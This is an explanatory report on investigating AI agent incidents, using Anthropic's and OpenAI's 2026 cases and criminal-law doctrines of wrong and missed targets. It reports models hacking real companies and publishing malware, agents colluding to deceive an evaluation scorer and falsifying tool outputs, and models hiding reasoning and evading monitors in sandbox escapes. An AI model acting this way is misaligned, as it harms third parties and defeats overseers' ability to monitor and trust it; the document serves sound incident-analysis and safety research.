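The fullest public account of these methods is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the hacking exercises in which Claude models entered real systems. In July the company had found three such incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts. It first judged them closer to operational failures, relying on Claude's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers). On that reading, a faulty setup had led the models to a false belief, and the setup was the main thing to fix.

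In September, after running experiments on the same transcripts, Anthropic changed that verdict to misalignment. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

When a model writes that it is in a simulation, the sentence may express a belief that guides its actions, or it may be text the model produces before doing what it would have done anyway. The wording would be the same in both cases, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart. Even then the answer may be disputable, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

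The July search also missed a batch of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. Estimates of how often a kind of failure happens therefore depend on how thorough the search was.

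### Actions and tool outputs

The log of actions and tool outputs is usually the best evidence of what happened, in what order, and what information the agent had received by each point. An investigator needs all of this to identify an environment surprise. In the database story, where a colleague had pointed the "test" address at the live server, the investigator would check whether anything the agent read before the deletion hinted at the change. If a query had just returned thousands of real customer records, the failure looks more like a capability error.

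Logs can also reveal causes of failure that a table of success rates would count as lack of skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up readily on difficult tasks. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn.

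The log gives much less evidence of why an agent acted. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site during its exercise, and the upload command would have been the same whether or not the model expected real people to install the package. Logs also may not show whether anyone was harmed. In one of the other incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, and Anthropic notes that it is hard to determine from the transcript alone whether this caused harm.

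### Chain of thought

Written reasoning can provide information missing from the log. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its users as real but treated them as part of the exercise. An investigator who reads this can rule out that the model took the company for a simulation, and can focus on why it thought it had permission.

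*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way could easily be lost. Reasoning can mislead readers through what it includes as well as what it omits.

Anthropic found an example of the first problem when it ran one of its monitors on the incident transcripts. The monitor, a language model followed by a second filter, looked for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it took the model's repeated remarks about a simulation as evidence that nobody was at risk. The July investigators had made much the same mistake. When the company removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about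 50%.

Monitors should still read the reasoning. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results. It makes sense to have one reader examine the trace with the reasoning and another without it, and to look closely wherever they disagree.

Omissions are harder to deal with, and training can cause them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating on a task can lead them to hide the bad behaviour. A developer may then mistake less talk of cheating for an improvement. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning should therefore check whether training ever penalised the content of that reasoning.

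Models can also do more than before without writing anything down. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The research paper behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show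 how often models keep content out of their reasoning without being told to.

If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without written working, it can presumably decide to take a shortcut without it too. A wrong goal may therefore leave no mark in the reasoning. Watching actions alone is no complete answer either. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网 reports. (These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's total.)

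### Questions put to a paused run

Questioning a model may reveal information missing from what it wrote while working. To test this, Anthropic cut a transcript off at a chosen point, added a human message asking about the situation, and collected the model's replies. Repeating this at points throughout the run shows how the replies change.

Shortly after committing to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly risked harm. To an investigator who asked only when it published the package, the model would have seemed sincerely mistaken.

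The answers also depended on things that had nothing to do with the evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. General questions such as "What's going on?" often got different answers from pointed ones about the real internet. The answers could also change abruptly when the system summarized the earlier part of the run to save space. After one such summary, late in the run, acknowledgements rose from almost none to about 40%.

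Anthropic also confronted the model with its own answers. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across all such exchanges, it fell back on claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That argument seems a little hasty, because the second question may have changed the belief, or the model may have had no settled belief to report, as the sceptics about model motives would expect.

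A model's later concessions also need careful interpretation. In 75% of its initial replies, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the company. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. But the second question nearly supplies the answer. The concessions are evidence against a simple lack of knowledge, because the model could work out the right answer when prompted, but they do not show that it had done so before the attack.

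### The same evidence out of context

Another test compares what a model can recognise with what it recognised during the run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%. For the research model, which spent a long stretch of its run debating whether the internet was real, the shares judged real were 66% out of context and 31% during the debate.

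In the database story, an investigator could show a fresh copy of the agent the two database names and ask which was the live one. If it answered correctly every time, that would be good evidence that the original failure was not due to a plain lack of ability. Better training in reading names would then probably not help much, and the investigator should look for what in the run caused the mistake.

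The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias, however. The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run was working on something else and could pass over it. The fresh copies also lacked the original instructions, which said there was no internet access and so gave the model a good reason to expect a simulation and discount realistic evidence. Some of the gap may reflect sensible use of context, but the test can't measure how much.

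### Resampling with edited evidence

In resampling, the investigator reruns a model from a chosen point in a trace, often after editing the evidence, to see whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues proposed a test of intention with the same structure, but they guaranteed an outcome, whereas Anthropic mostly changed what the model had reason to believe. The table gives some of Anthropic's results.

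| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Remarks that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated way to do it |
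| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Actions against the company barely changed, from about 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the site that access was not permitted | Actions against the company fell to about 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note to the user's message prohibiting access | Actions against the company fell to 0% |

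These results were the strongest evidence against the July verdict. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought the internet was a simulation, stronger signs of reality should have made it more cautious. Instead, it changed what it said but kept acting the same way until the evidence was conclusive. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on its belief that it had permission. Nobody could have established this difference from the models' actions, and their reasoning contained only clues to it.

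Rerunning a model also shows whether one trace is typical. The research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, in what looks like a conscientious decision, but it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns from that point. The chance of it stopping during a longer run depends on whether its successive decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a $1 - 0.945^{20}$, or about 68%, chance of stopping within twenty stretches. If a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

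A rerun from the middle of a trace also starts with everything the agent has already done in its context. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed the reminder. Resampling from a late point may therefore show how readily an agent continues bad behaviour rather than how readily it starts.

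Even a neutral edit to a model's reasoning can change its behavior. In one experiment, Anthropic wrote the opening words of the research model's reasoning. When Anthropic wrote that the company was real, the model backed off every time, and when it wrote that everything was simulated, the model carried on every time. But a neutral opening also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%. An investigator should therefore compare an edited run with both the original and a run containing an equally intrusive but irrelevant edit.

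The need to supply tool outputs further complicates longer reruns. Anthropic used a Claude model to imitate these outputs and other language models to grade the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated grader affects both sides of a comparison.

Building the whole scenario from scratch avoids the inherited history, but the model may recognize that the scenario is fake. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated hacking exercises, and in all of those runs it had described the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic therefore warns against reading too much into these rates.

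### Readings of internal activations

The remaining method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph of English. A *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. Neither tool relies on the model's account of itself, which makes both attractive when that account is in doubt.

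Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them, or 19%, the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although there was no such statement in the nearby text. The template lens also picked up uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in passages where the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable passages. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down.

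Readings of a model's internal state only suggest what it intended. The autoencoder's output is sometimes false, and the template lens only gives scores for single words. Some of the most damning readings may also reveal little. In 4% of 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and would probably have continued afterwards, so the phrase may just describe the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. An investigator can use such readings to choose the next resampling experiment, but they are too weak to decide a verdict.

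Anthropic says it trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly surprising after what happened in July. Familiar evidence is easier to read, but a well-controlled resampling experiment seems to be a better guide to which belief an action depended on.

### Working without the model

Outside investigators may have far fewer options. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on behalf of two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,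 reasoning and collaboration*.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But they could not question the main model involved or resample its runs, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

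The agreed scope covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigator would need answers to the three omitted questions to tell whether the agents had learned a wrong goal or were reacting to one badly designed test.

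Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. An AI system reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and classified about 60% as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30% as primarily interested in task solutions or other agents' runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

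Despite its faults, the reasoning was essential to understanding the agents' behavior here. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a way to work out the answers they needed to submit, but they kept going for days. According to their reasoning, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers. Their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake.

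This belief also gave the agents a reason to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and a good enough falsification might not be detectable from the transcript. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. The log is the best evidence of what happened only if the agent could not alter it. If the agent could, an investigator should compare the log with records the agent could not reach, such as those of the server it contacted.

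Nobody could have read that much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and its review suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

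Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that the analysis model had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The model could have made the error just by being too credulous, as Anthropic's monitor was. Such credulity is a serious weakness in an investigation of whether agents knew they were doing wrong, because an overly charitable summary can make a knowing act look like an innocent mistake. A human needs to read the original text in the cases that decide the verdict.

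### The record a replay needs

Whether an investigator can use these methods depends largely on what somebody saved before the failure. In 2025 researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the email, the prompts, the reasoning and the outputs.

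Their recommendations, together with the experience of the 2026 investigations, suggest the following minimum.

| What to keep | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input to the model at every step, including standing instructions, tool results and any summary of earlier text | Replacing the original text with a summary can change the model's answers |
| The model's reasoning, replies and tool calls | They identify the points from which to restart |
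| Logs of the software around the model | A fault there may have hidden an error message from the model |
| The model's version, random seed and temperature (a setting for how much its choices vary) | Another version or setting may behave differently |
| The tools' versions, permissions and error messages | The investigator has to rebuild or imitate the tools |
| The state of the tools and environment before, during and after the run | It shows what was true when the agent acted |
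| Times and identifiers | They connect the agent's log to records held elsewhere |

The investigator also needs access to the same version of the model. Saved settings are of little use if the developer has withdrawn that model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Even a complete record may not reproduce the original run exactly, so it is better to do many reruns and compare how often each result occurs.

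Keeping full logs is expensive and intrusive, since they may contain customers' private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting an edited version in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators, for a default period that the developer can extend if a case needs more work. In 2025 Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it, which may make a full investigation impossible.

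The state of the environment is perhaps the easiest item to lose, because the agent's own log often doesn't record it. Suppose the colleague who pointed the "test" address at the live server corrects the mistake before anyone investigates. Without a record of the earlier setting, the investigator will find that the live database is gone even though the agent appears to have deleted the right one.

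## Wrong target or missed target

Once investigators have a reasonable idea of what an agent was aiming at, they can compare it with what the agent actually affected. Two of criminal law's categories, the wrong target and the missed target, cover such mismatches. German lawyers call the first *error in persona* (*in objecto* if the target is a thing) and the second *aberratio ictus*, a straying of the blow. For AI agents, the distinction should help locate the fault, since an agent misidentifies a target before it acts but misses one while acting or afterwards.

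### The man at dusk

The best-known wrong-target case comes from Prussia. In Universität Bonn's account for law students, Rosahl promised Rose a large reward for shooting a carpenter named Schliebe, whom Rose knew well. Rose lay in wait, and at dusk he mistook a man named Harnisch for Schliebe and shot him dead.

The mistake did not help Rose, because he meant to kill the person in front of him and did so. Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, still applies this rule when the intended and actual targets are legally equivalent. The court explained in BGH (2024) that a mistake about identity is then irrelevant, because the target's identity is not part of the definition of the offence. Schliebe and Harnisch were legally equivalent because both were human beings. A hunter who mistakes a walker for a deer lacks the intention that murder requires, because the two are not legally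 equivalent.

Now suppose Rose had aimed at the real Schliebe and hit Harnisch, who was walking behind him. On the prevailing German view, Rose attempted to kill Schliebe and, if he was careless, negligently killed Harnisch, because he had fixed his intention on one particular person, Schliebe. If Rose saw Harnisch there and accepted that he might hit him, he killed Harnisch intentionally. Heinrich (2025), in a worksheet for law students, lists two rival views: that the miss makes no difference, and that it matters only when the harm is to something as personal as life, not when it is to property.

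### Intent that follows the bullet

English judges would convict Rose of murdering Harnisch in both versions. Under the doctrine of *transferred malice*, which Americans call *transferred intent*, someone who tries to harm one person and harms another is as guilty as if he had harmed the person he intended to.

In *Latimer* (1886), a soldier swung his belt at a man in a pub. The belt glanced off and badly cut the face of a woman nearby. The jury found that he had no reason to expect her injury, but the judges upheld his conviction for wounding her. On the prevailing German view, he would be liable for what he did to the man. He would be liable for the woman's injury only if he had been careless, which the jury's finding seems to rule out.

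*Pembliton* (1874) shows a limit of the transfer, since an intention to hurt people did not count as an intention to damage property. A man threw a stone at people he had been fighting in the street, and it broke a pub window. The jury found that he meant to hit the people and not the window, so the judges quashed his conviction for malicious damage. He might have been guilty if he had known that the window was at risk and thrown the stone anyway.

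The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, contains a statutory rule with the same effect as the English one. When an offence requires the defendant to have caused a result purposely or knowingly, section 2.03 treats that requirement as met if the actual result differs from the intended one only in that a different person or different property was harmed.

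The English approach is simpler to apply and spares juries some fine distinctions, but the German formula is a better model for an incident report. "Attempted to kill Schliebe, negligently killed Harnisch" records both that the intended outcome didn't happen and that another one did. If an agent set out to delete the test database and wiped the live one instead, the test database may still be there, which a developer about to repeat the command would want to know.

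### Judgement and performance

Outside the law, people who study how errors happen draw a similar distinction. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. A mismatch between his purchases and the detective's notes is instead a mistake in the notes.

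In an agent's run, the principal's instruction corresponds to the list, and the agent's final message corresponds to the detective's notes. An agent that reports "test database deleted" after wiping the live one has made one mistake in acting and another in reporting, and either could occur without the other.

Anscombe's shopper may have misread the label, or he may have picked up the packet next to the one he was looking at. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), gives these failures different names. A *mistake* is a failure of judgement in choosing an objective or the means to it, even if the person then carries out the plan perfectly. A *slip* is a failure to carry out the plan as intended. Reason thinks people find their own mistakes harder to notice than their slips, because a mistaken plan can go exactly as expected for a long time.

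Choosing a wrong target can be a slip rather than a mistake, so the distinction between wrong and missed targets does not match the one between mistakes and slips. Reason counts it as a slip when someone acting on autopilot accepts a similar object in the expected place. In law, a gunman who did this would have chosen a wrong target. So when an agent confuses two database names, it has chosen a wrong target in the legal sense, but it may have made a mistake by reasoning its way to the wrong name or a slip by simply copying it.

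Rerunning the agent from just before the command can help distinguish the two. If it names the live database almost every time, something in its context is causing the error. If it names the right one in nineteen reruns out of twenty, the original command was closer to a slip, which can happen because language models usually choose each word with some randomness. Antipov's account of the July database loss, in which Claude Opus 5 supplied the live address instead of the scratch one, fits either explanation.

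The right fix depends on whether the agent chose the wrong target or missed the right one. Asking the agent to reread its command before running it would catch many slips. It would do little for an agent that believes the live database is the test one, because the command would still look right on a second reading. That agent needs to see an independent fact about the database, such as the number of customers in it.

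### Targets that an agent knows only by name

Rose saw the man he shot, but software agents act through names, addresses and identifiers, which makes it harder to tell a wrong target from a missed one. The same difficulty arises in criminal law when someone kills at a distance. Suppose a man wires a bomb to his enemy's car, and it kills the enemy's brother, who is driving. German lawyers have argued both that the bomber misidentified the driver and that he missed the owner.

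The redirected address in the database story raises the same doubt. The agent sent its command to "test", the right name, but the live server received it. The agent could have misidentified the server behind the address, or it could have chosen the right target and had its command sent to the wrong one. Choosing between these descriptions makes no practical difference. An investigator will learn more by comparing the object identified in the agent's reasoning, the object named in the command, and the object that changed.

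| Reasoning picks out | Command names | Object that changed | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database, taken for the test one | Live database | Live database | Wrong target |
| Test database | Live database | Live database | Slip while writing the command |
| Test database | Test database | Live database | Missed target, with the fault beyond the command |

The second row depends on the written reasoning, which may be incomplete or untrue. The third row doesn't show whether the agent should have noticed that something was wrong.

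One of Anthropic's hacking incidents resembles the last row. Claude Mythos 5 had read that a user at its fictional target regularly installed a certain software package. No package with that name existed yet on the public site, so the model published a malicious one. According to Anthropic, 15 outside machines installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new packages. The model had not aimed at any of these firms. But when one firm's scanner leaked its access credentials, the model assumed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise and used the credentials to enter the firm's real database. A single label for the run would not show that a missed target had led to a wrong one.

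The comparison with a stray bullet is imperfect here. Anyone can download a public package, so affecting strangers was likely and hardly an accident. The model had also written early in the run that publishing to the real site would be a real attack.

### When a delegate picks the wrong victim

An agent acts for somebody else, so its principal's position needs separate treatment. Rosahl had told Rose to kill Schliebe, whom Rose knew well, but was not there when Rose fired. From Rosahl's side, the shot meant for Schliebe hit Harnisch, which seems like a missed target even though Rose hit the person he was aiming at.

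Heinrich's worksheet sets out the three main answers German lawyers have given. The Prussian court held in 1859 that a mistake that is irrelevant for the killer is also irrelevant for the person who hired him. Rosahl had brought about Rose's decision to kill, and it would be unfair to treat him better than Rose. The standard objection is that if Rose noticed his error and went back and killed Schliebe, Rosahl would be guilty of inciting two murders, though he wanted only one.

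In the farm-heir case of 1990, the Bundesgerichtshof chose a more flexible test. A farmer hired a man to kill his son and showed him a photograph. The killer waited in a dark stable and shot a neighbour, whom he mistook for the son. The judges treated the father as an inciter of the completed murder because the mix-up was foreseeable from ordinary experience and did not call for a different assessment of the crime. Some scholars prefer to ask whether the hirer left it to the killer to identify the victim. Heinrich reports complaints that both tests are vague. The scholars' test has a further problem, because a killer whose instructions leave him nothing to identify will often just be following them, and so will make no mistake of identity.

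The remaining view treats the error as a missed target for the hirer. Its supporters, including Heinrich, argue that it should not matter whether someone sends out a mechanical tool that goes astray or a human tool that errs. The killer is wrong about the victim, while the hirer is wrong about how events will unfold. Most supporters would convict the hirer of negligent killing and attempted incitement to murder. Critics reply that this is too lenient on the person who started it all.

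In an English case from the 1570s, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple on the advice of Alexander Archer. She ate a little and handed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders objected mildly but let the child eat it to avoid giving himself away, and she died. Lawyers usually cite the case for transferred malice, because Saunders was guilty of murdering a daughter he had not meant to harm. But the judges held that Archer was not an accessory to that murder, because he had only advised killing the wife.

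Later writers said Archer escaped liability because Saunders kept silent. Saunders had watched the poison go to the wrong person and let it happen, which was his own decision rather than an accident in carrying out Archer's plan. In *Crown Law* (1762), the judge Michael Foster was harsher on a hirer whose killer makes an honest mistake. If a hirer describes the victim to a stranger and the stranger kills someone else who fits the description, Foster would hold the hirer responsible, since the killer had no other guide.

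### Three fires

The arson case in BGH (2024) resembles a software incident. A man wanted revenge on somebody he suspected of reporting him to the police, and recruited an acquaintance to burn a garage on that person's family farm. He pointed out the farm briefly from a moving car in the dark, and sent a screenshot of the address with the wrong house number. The online map led the arsonists to a property 500 metres away, where they set fire to another family's garage. The owner put the fire out.

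The recruiter had heard that the job was done, but when he visited the farm the next day he found it untouched. He told the acquaintance to try again that evening, without finding out what had gone wrong, and the arsonists went back to the same wrong garage. The recruiter again heard that they had succeeded and again found the farm undamaged. This time he had the acquaintance show him where they had been. The recruiter slapped him, drove him to the right farm and told him to burn that house. The third fire did 1.6 million euros of damage.

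The BGH upheld his conviction for inciting all three fires. The two properties were legally equivalent, and the confusion was foreseeable because he had caused it with the quick drive past in the dark and the wrong address. He had also knowingly given up control over what happened next. The judges said the arsonists' error was based on a perception appropriate to the situation. The ruling does not resolve the objection about a killer who goes back for the right victim on his own, because each fire here followed a new request.

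Repeating a failed instruction without diagnosing the failure can easily produce the same failure again. On the third attempt, correcting the identification of the target brought the arsonists to the right place, which supports the view that they were capable of burning the right garage all along. The evidence is weak, because the recruiter had also hit his delegate, and that may have contributed to the change.

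The dispute over Rosahl is less troublesome if more than one answer can be true. When an agent confuses two database names, it has chosen a wrong target and its principal has missed one. An investigator should record both descriptions, since they lead to different questions: what the agent perceived and inferred, and what the principal supplied. The argument about erring tools is, if anything, easier to accept for software than for a hired killer, because there is no responsible human in between whom it might excuse. For finding the cause, though, the test from the farm-heir case is more useful, because it directs attention to the photograph, the darkness and the house number.

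The second-killing objection also has a practical counterpart. Suppose an agent that was supposed to delete the test database deletes the live one, notices the error and then deletes the test database too. Its final report that the test database is gone will be true, and a check of only the intended outcome will pass.

### Four runs against a real company

Claude Opus 4.7's attack is the clearest recent case of an agent choosing the wrong target. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the confusion was possible because the firm that built the exercise had given the fictional target a name that matched an active website. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the secret information it had to find.

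That information was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the correct system without success. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the fictional company and found the real one. Over about the next hundred actions, it downloaded every user's email address, read users' data, deleted an account and took people's chat histories. It lost access about fifty actions later.

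In all four runs that went this way, the model mistook the same company for the target, so a random slip is a poor explanation. Anthropic selected these runs because they had gone wrong, so they do not show how often the confusion occurs. In the real system, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", and "CTF" is the usual abbreviation for this kind of exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left the accounts there. If so, earlier intrusions may have made the real company look more like part of the exercise to later instances.

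In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the system was real did not cause any of the runs to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in each incident Claude believed it was still operating inside the simulation, which is misleading for Opus 4.7.

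The answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions were consistent with this. When asked at various points whether this was a real operating company, the model said yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When asked about authorisation, it claimed to have it 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure, so it never answered no to either question. When it had to assign probabilities, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

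The misidentification was therefore narrower than the phrase "mistook a real company for a fictional one" suggests. Opus 4.7 was roughly right about what kind of thing it was attacking, as Rose was right that he was shooting at a man, but it mistook a stranger for a participant.

### What the edited replays separate

The overall results of Anthropic's edited reruns combine only reading pages or data with more aggressive actions, but it is useful to separate the two. The figures are percentages of reruns.

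| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | about 69 |
| Record of a business several years old | 50.0 | 16.7 | about 67 |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 | about 23 |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 48. If Anthropic did 48 reruns of each version, the drop from 69% to 67% is one rerun, and the access notice cut the more aggressive actions from ten reruns to one.

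In the replays, the belief that the attack was allowed affected the attack, but the belief that the target was not real did not.

These edits do not separate permission from identity. From a notice forbidding access, the model can learn that it has no permission, but it can also infer that the company never agreed to take part in any exercise. The business record doesn't settle identity either, because a company can be several years old and still have an arrangement with the organisers. A further edit could separate the two by stating that the company has no connection with the exercise, without mentioning permission. If the attacks then stopped, this would confirm that the model had attacked because it misidentified the company. If they continued, the model's confidence in its permission must have rested on something else, such as its ability to reach the site.

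The evidence already leans slightly towards a mistake about permission. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 where its authorisation came from, the model in one reply gave a 95% probability that it was authorised and explained that taking part in an exercise with a defined target was itself the authorisation. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time, so it is hard to call the error a considered judgement about who owned the site. The law has a separate category for mistakes about permission, and Opus 4.7's error belongs there at least as much as with Rose's.

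### Does a wrong target mean a capability error?

In the simplest cases, the legal labels are useful because they show where in the run the fault occurred. An agent that reads "prod-2" as "test-2" has a fault in perception, and one that chooses the right name but types the wrong one has a fault in execution. Both are capability errors under the definitions used for agents.

The redirected address shows that the mapping isn't reliable. If a competent agent had no way of noticing the redirect, the cause was an environment surprise, whether one calls the result a wrong target or a missed one. The legal categories describe how the result differed from the aim, and either a careless agent or a change in the world can cause that difference.

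Opus 4.7 presents a different problem. Its conclusion that the company was fair game was a fault in reasoning, which fits the definition of a capability error. But it did not lack the ability to reason better. With prompting, it could work out that nobody had authorised the attack. It also gave a one in four chance to having found an unrelated company, and attacked anyway. (A probability that a model produces on request may not be one that guided its actions.)

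Anthropic gave nine models the run up to the moment when Opus 4.7 found the company, and counted how often each declined to proceed on its next turn. Opus 4.7 declined about 17% of the time, the lowest rate. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 declined a little under half the time, and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. So there was enough evidence by that point for a more careful model to hold back, which counts against calling the incident a pure environment surprise, even though the environment was badly misconfigured. The comparison is weakened by covering only one turn and by having the other models continue a run they had not begun.

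Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, which seems more accurate than calling it inability. The incident is a case of a wrong target, which the model chose on an assumption it hardly ever examined. Training it to distinguish similar company names would not address the problem, because it knew that the company was real and that real people used the site. Clearer limits on the exercise and training to check ownership before attacking are more promising. The evidence also does not support a learned goal of breaking into companies, since the operator's prohibition stopped the behaviour completely.

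### One verdict, several causes

Criminal courts can often stop once they have found that a misidentification does not affect guilt. In an example from Hefendehl's *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, a man is determined to shoot X. A second man, who wants Y dead, tells him that the approaching Y is X, and the first man shoots and kills Y. He is guilty of killing Y, just as he would be if he had made the mistake on his own.

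Rose misjudged a figure in poor light, Hefendehl's gunman was deliberately deceived, and the German arsonists had the wrong address. To prevent similar errors in an agent, an engineer would need to provide better perception, protection against planted information, and correct instructions, respectively. A report that recorded only "wrong target" for all three would leave out the cause of each error, which the engineer most needs to know.

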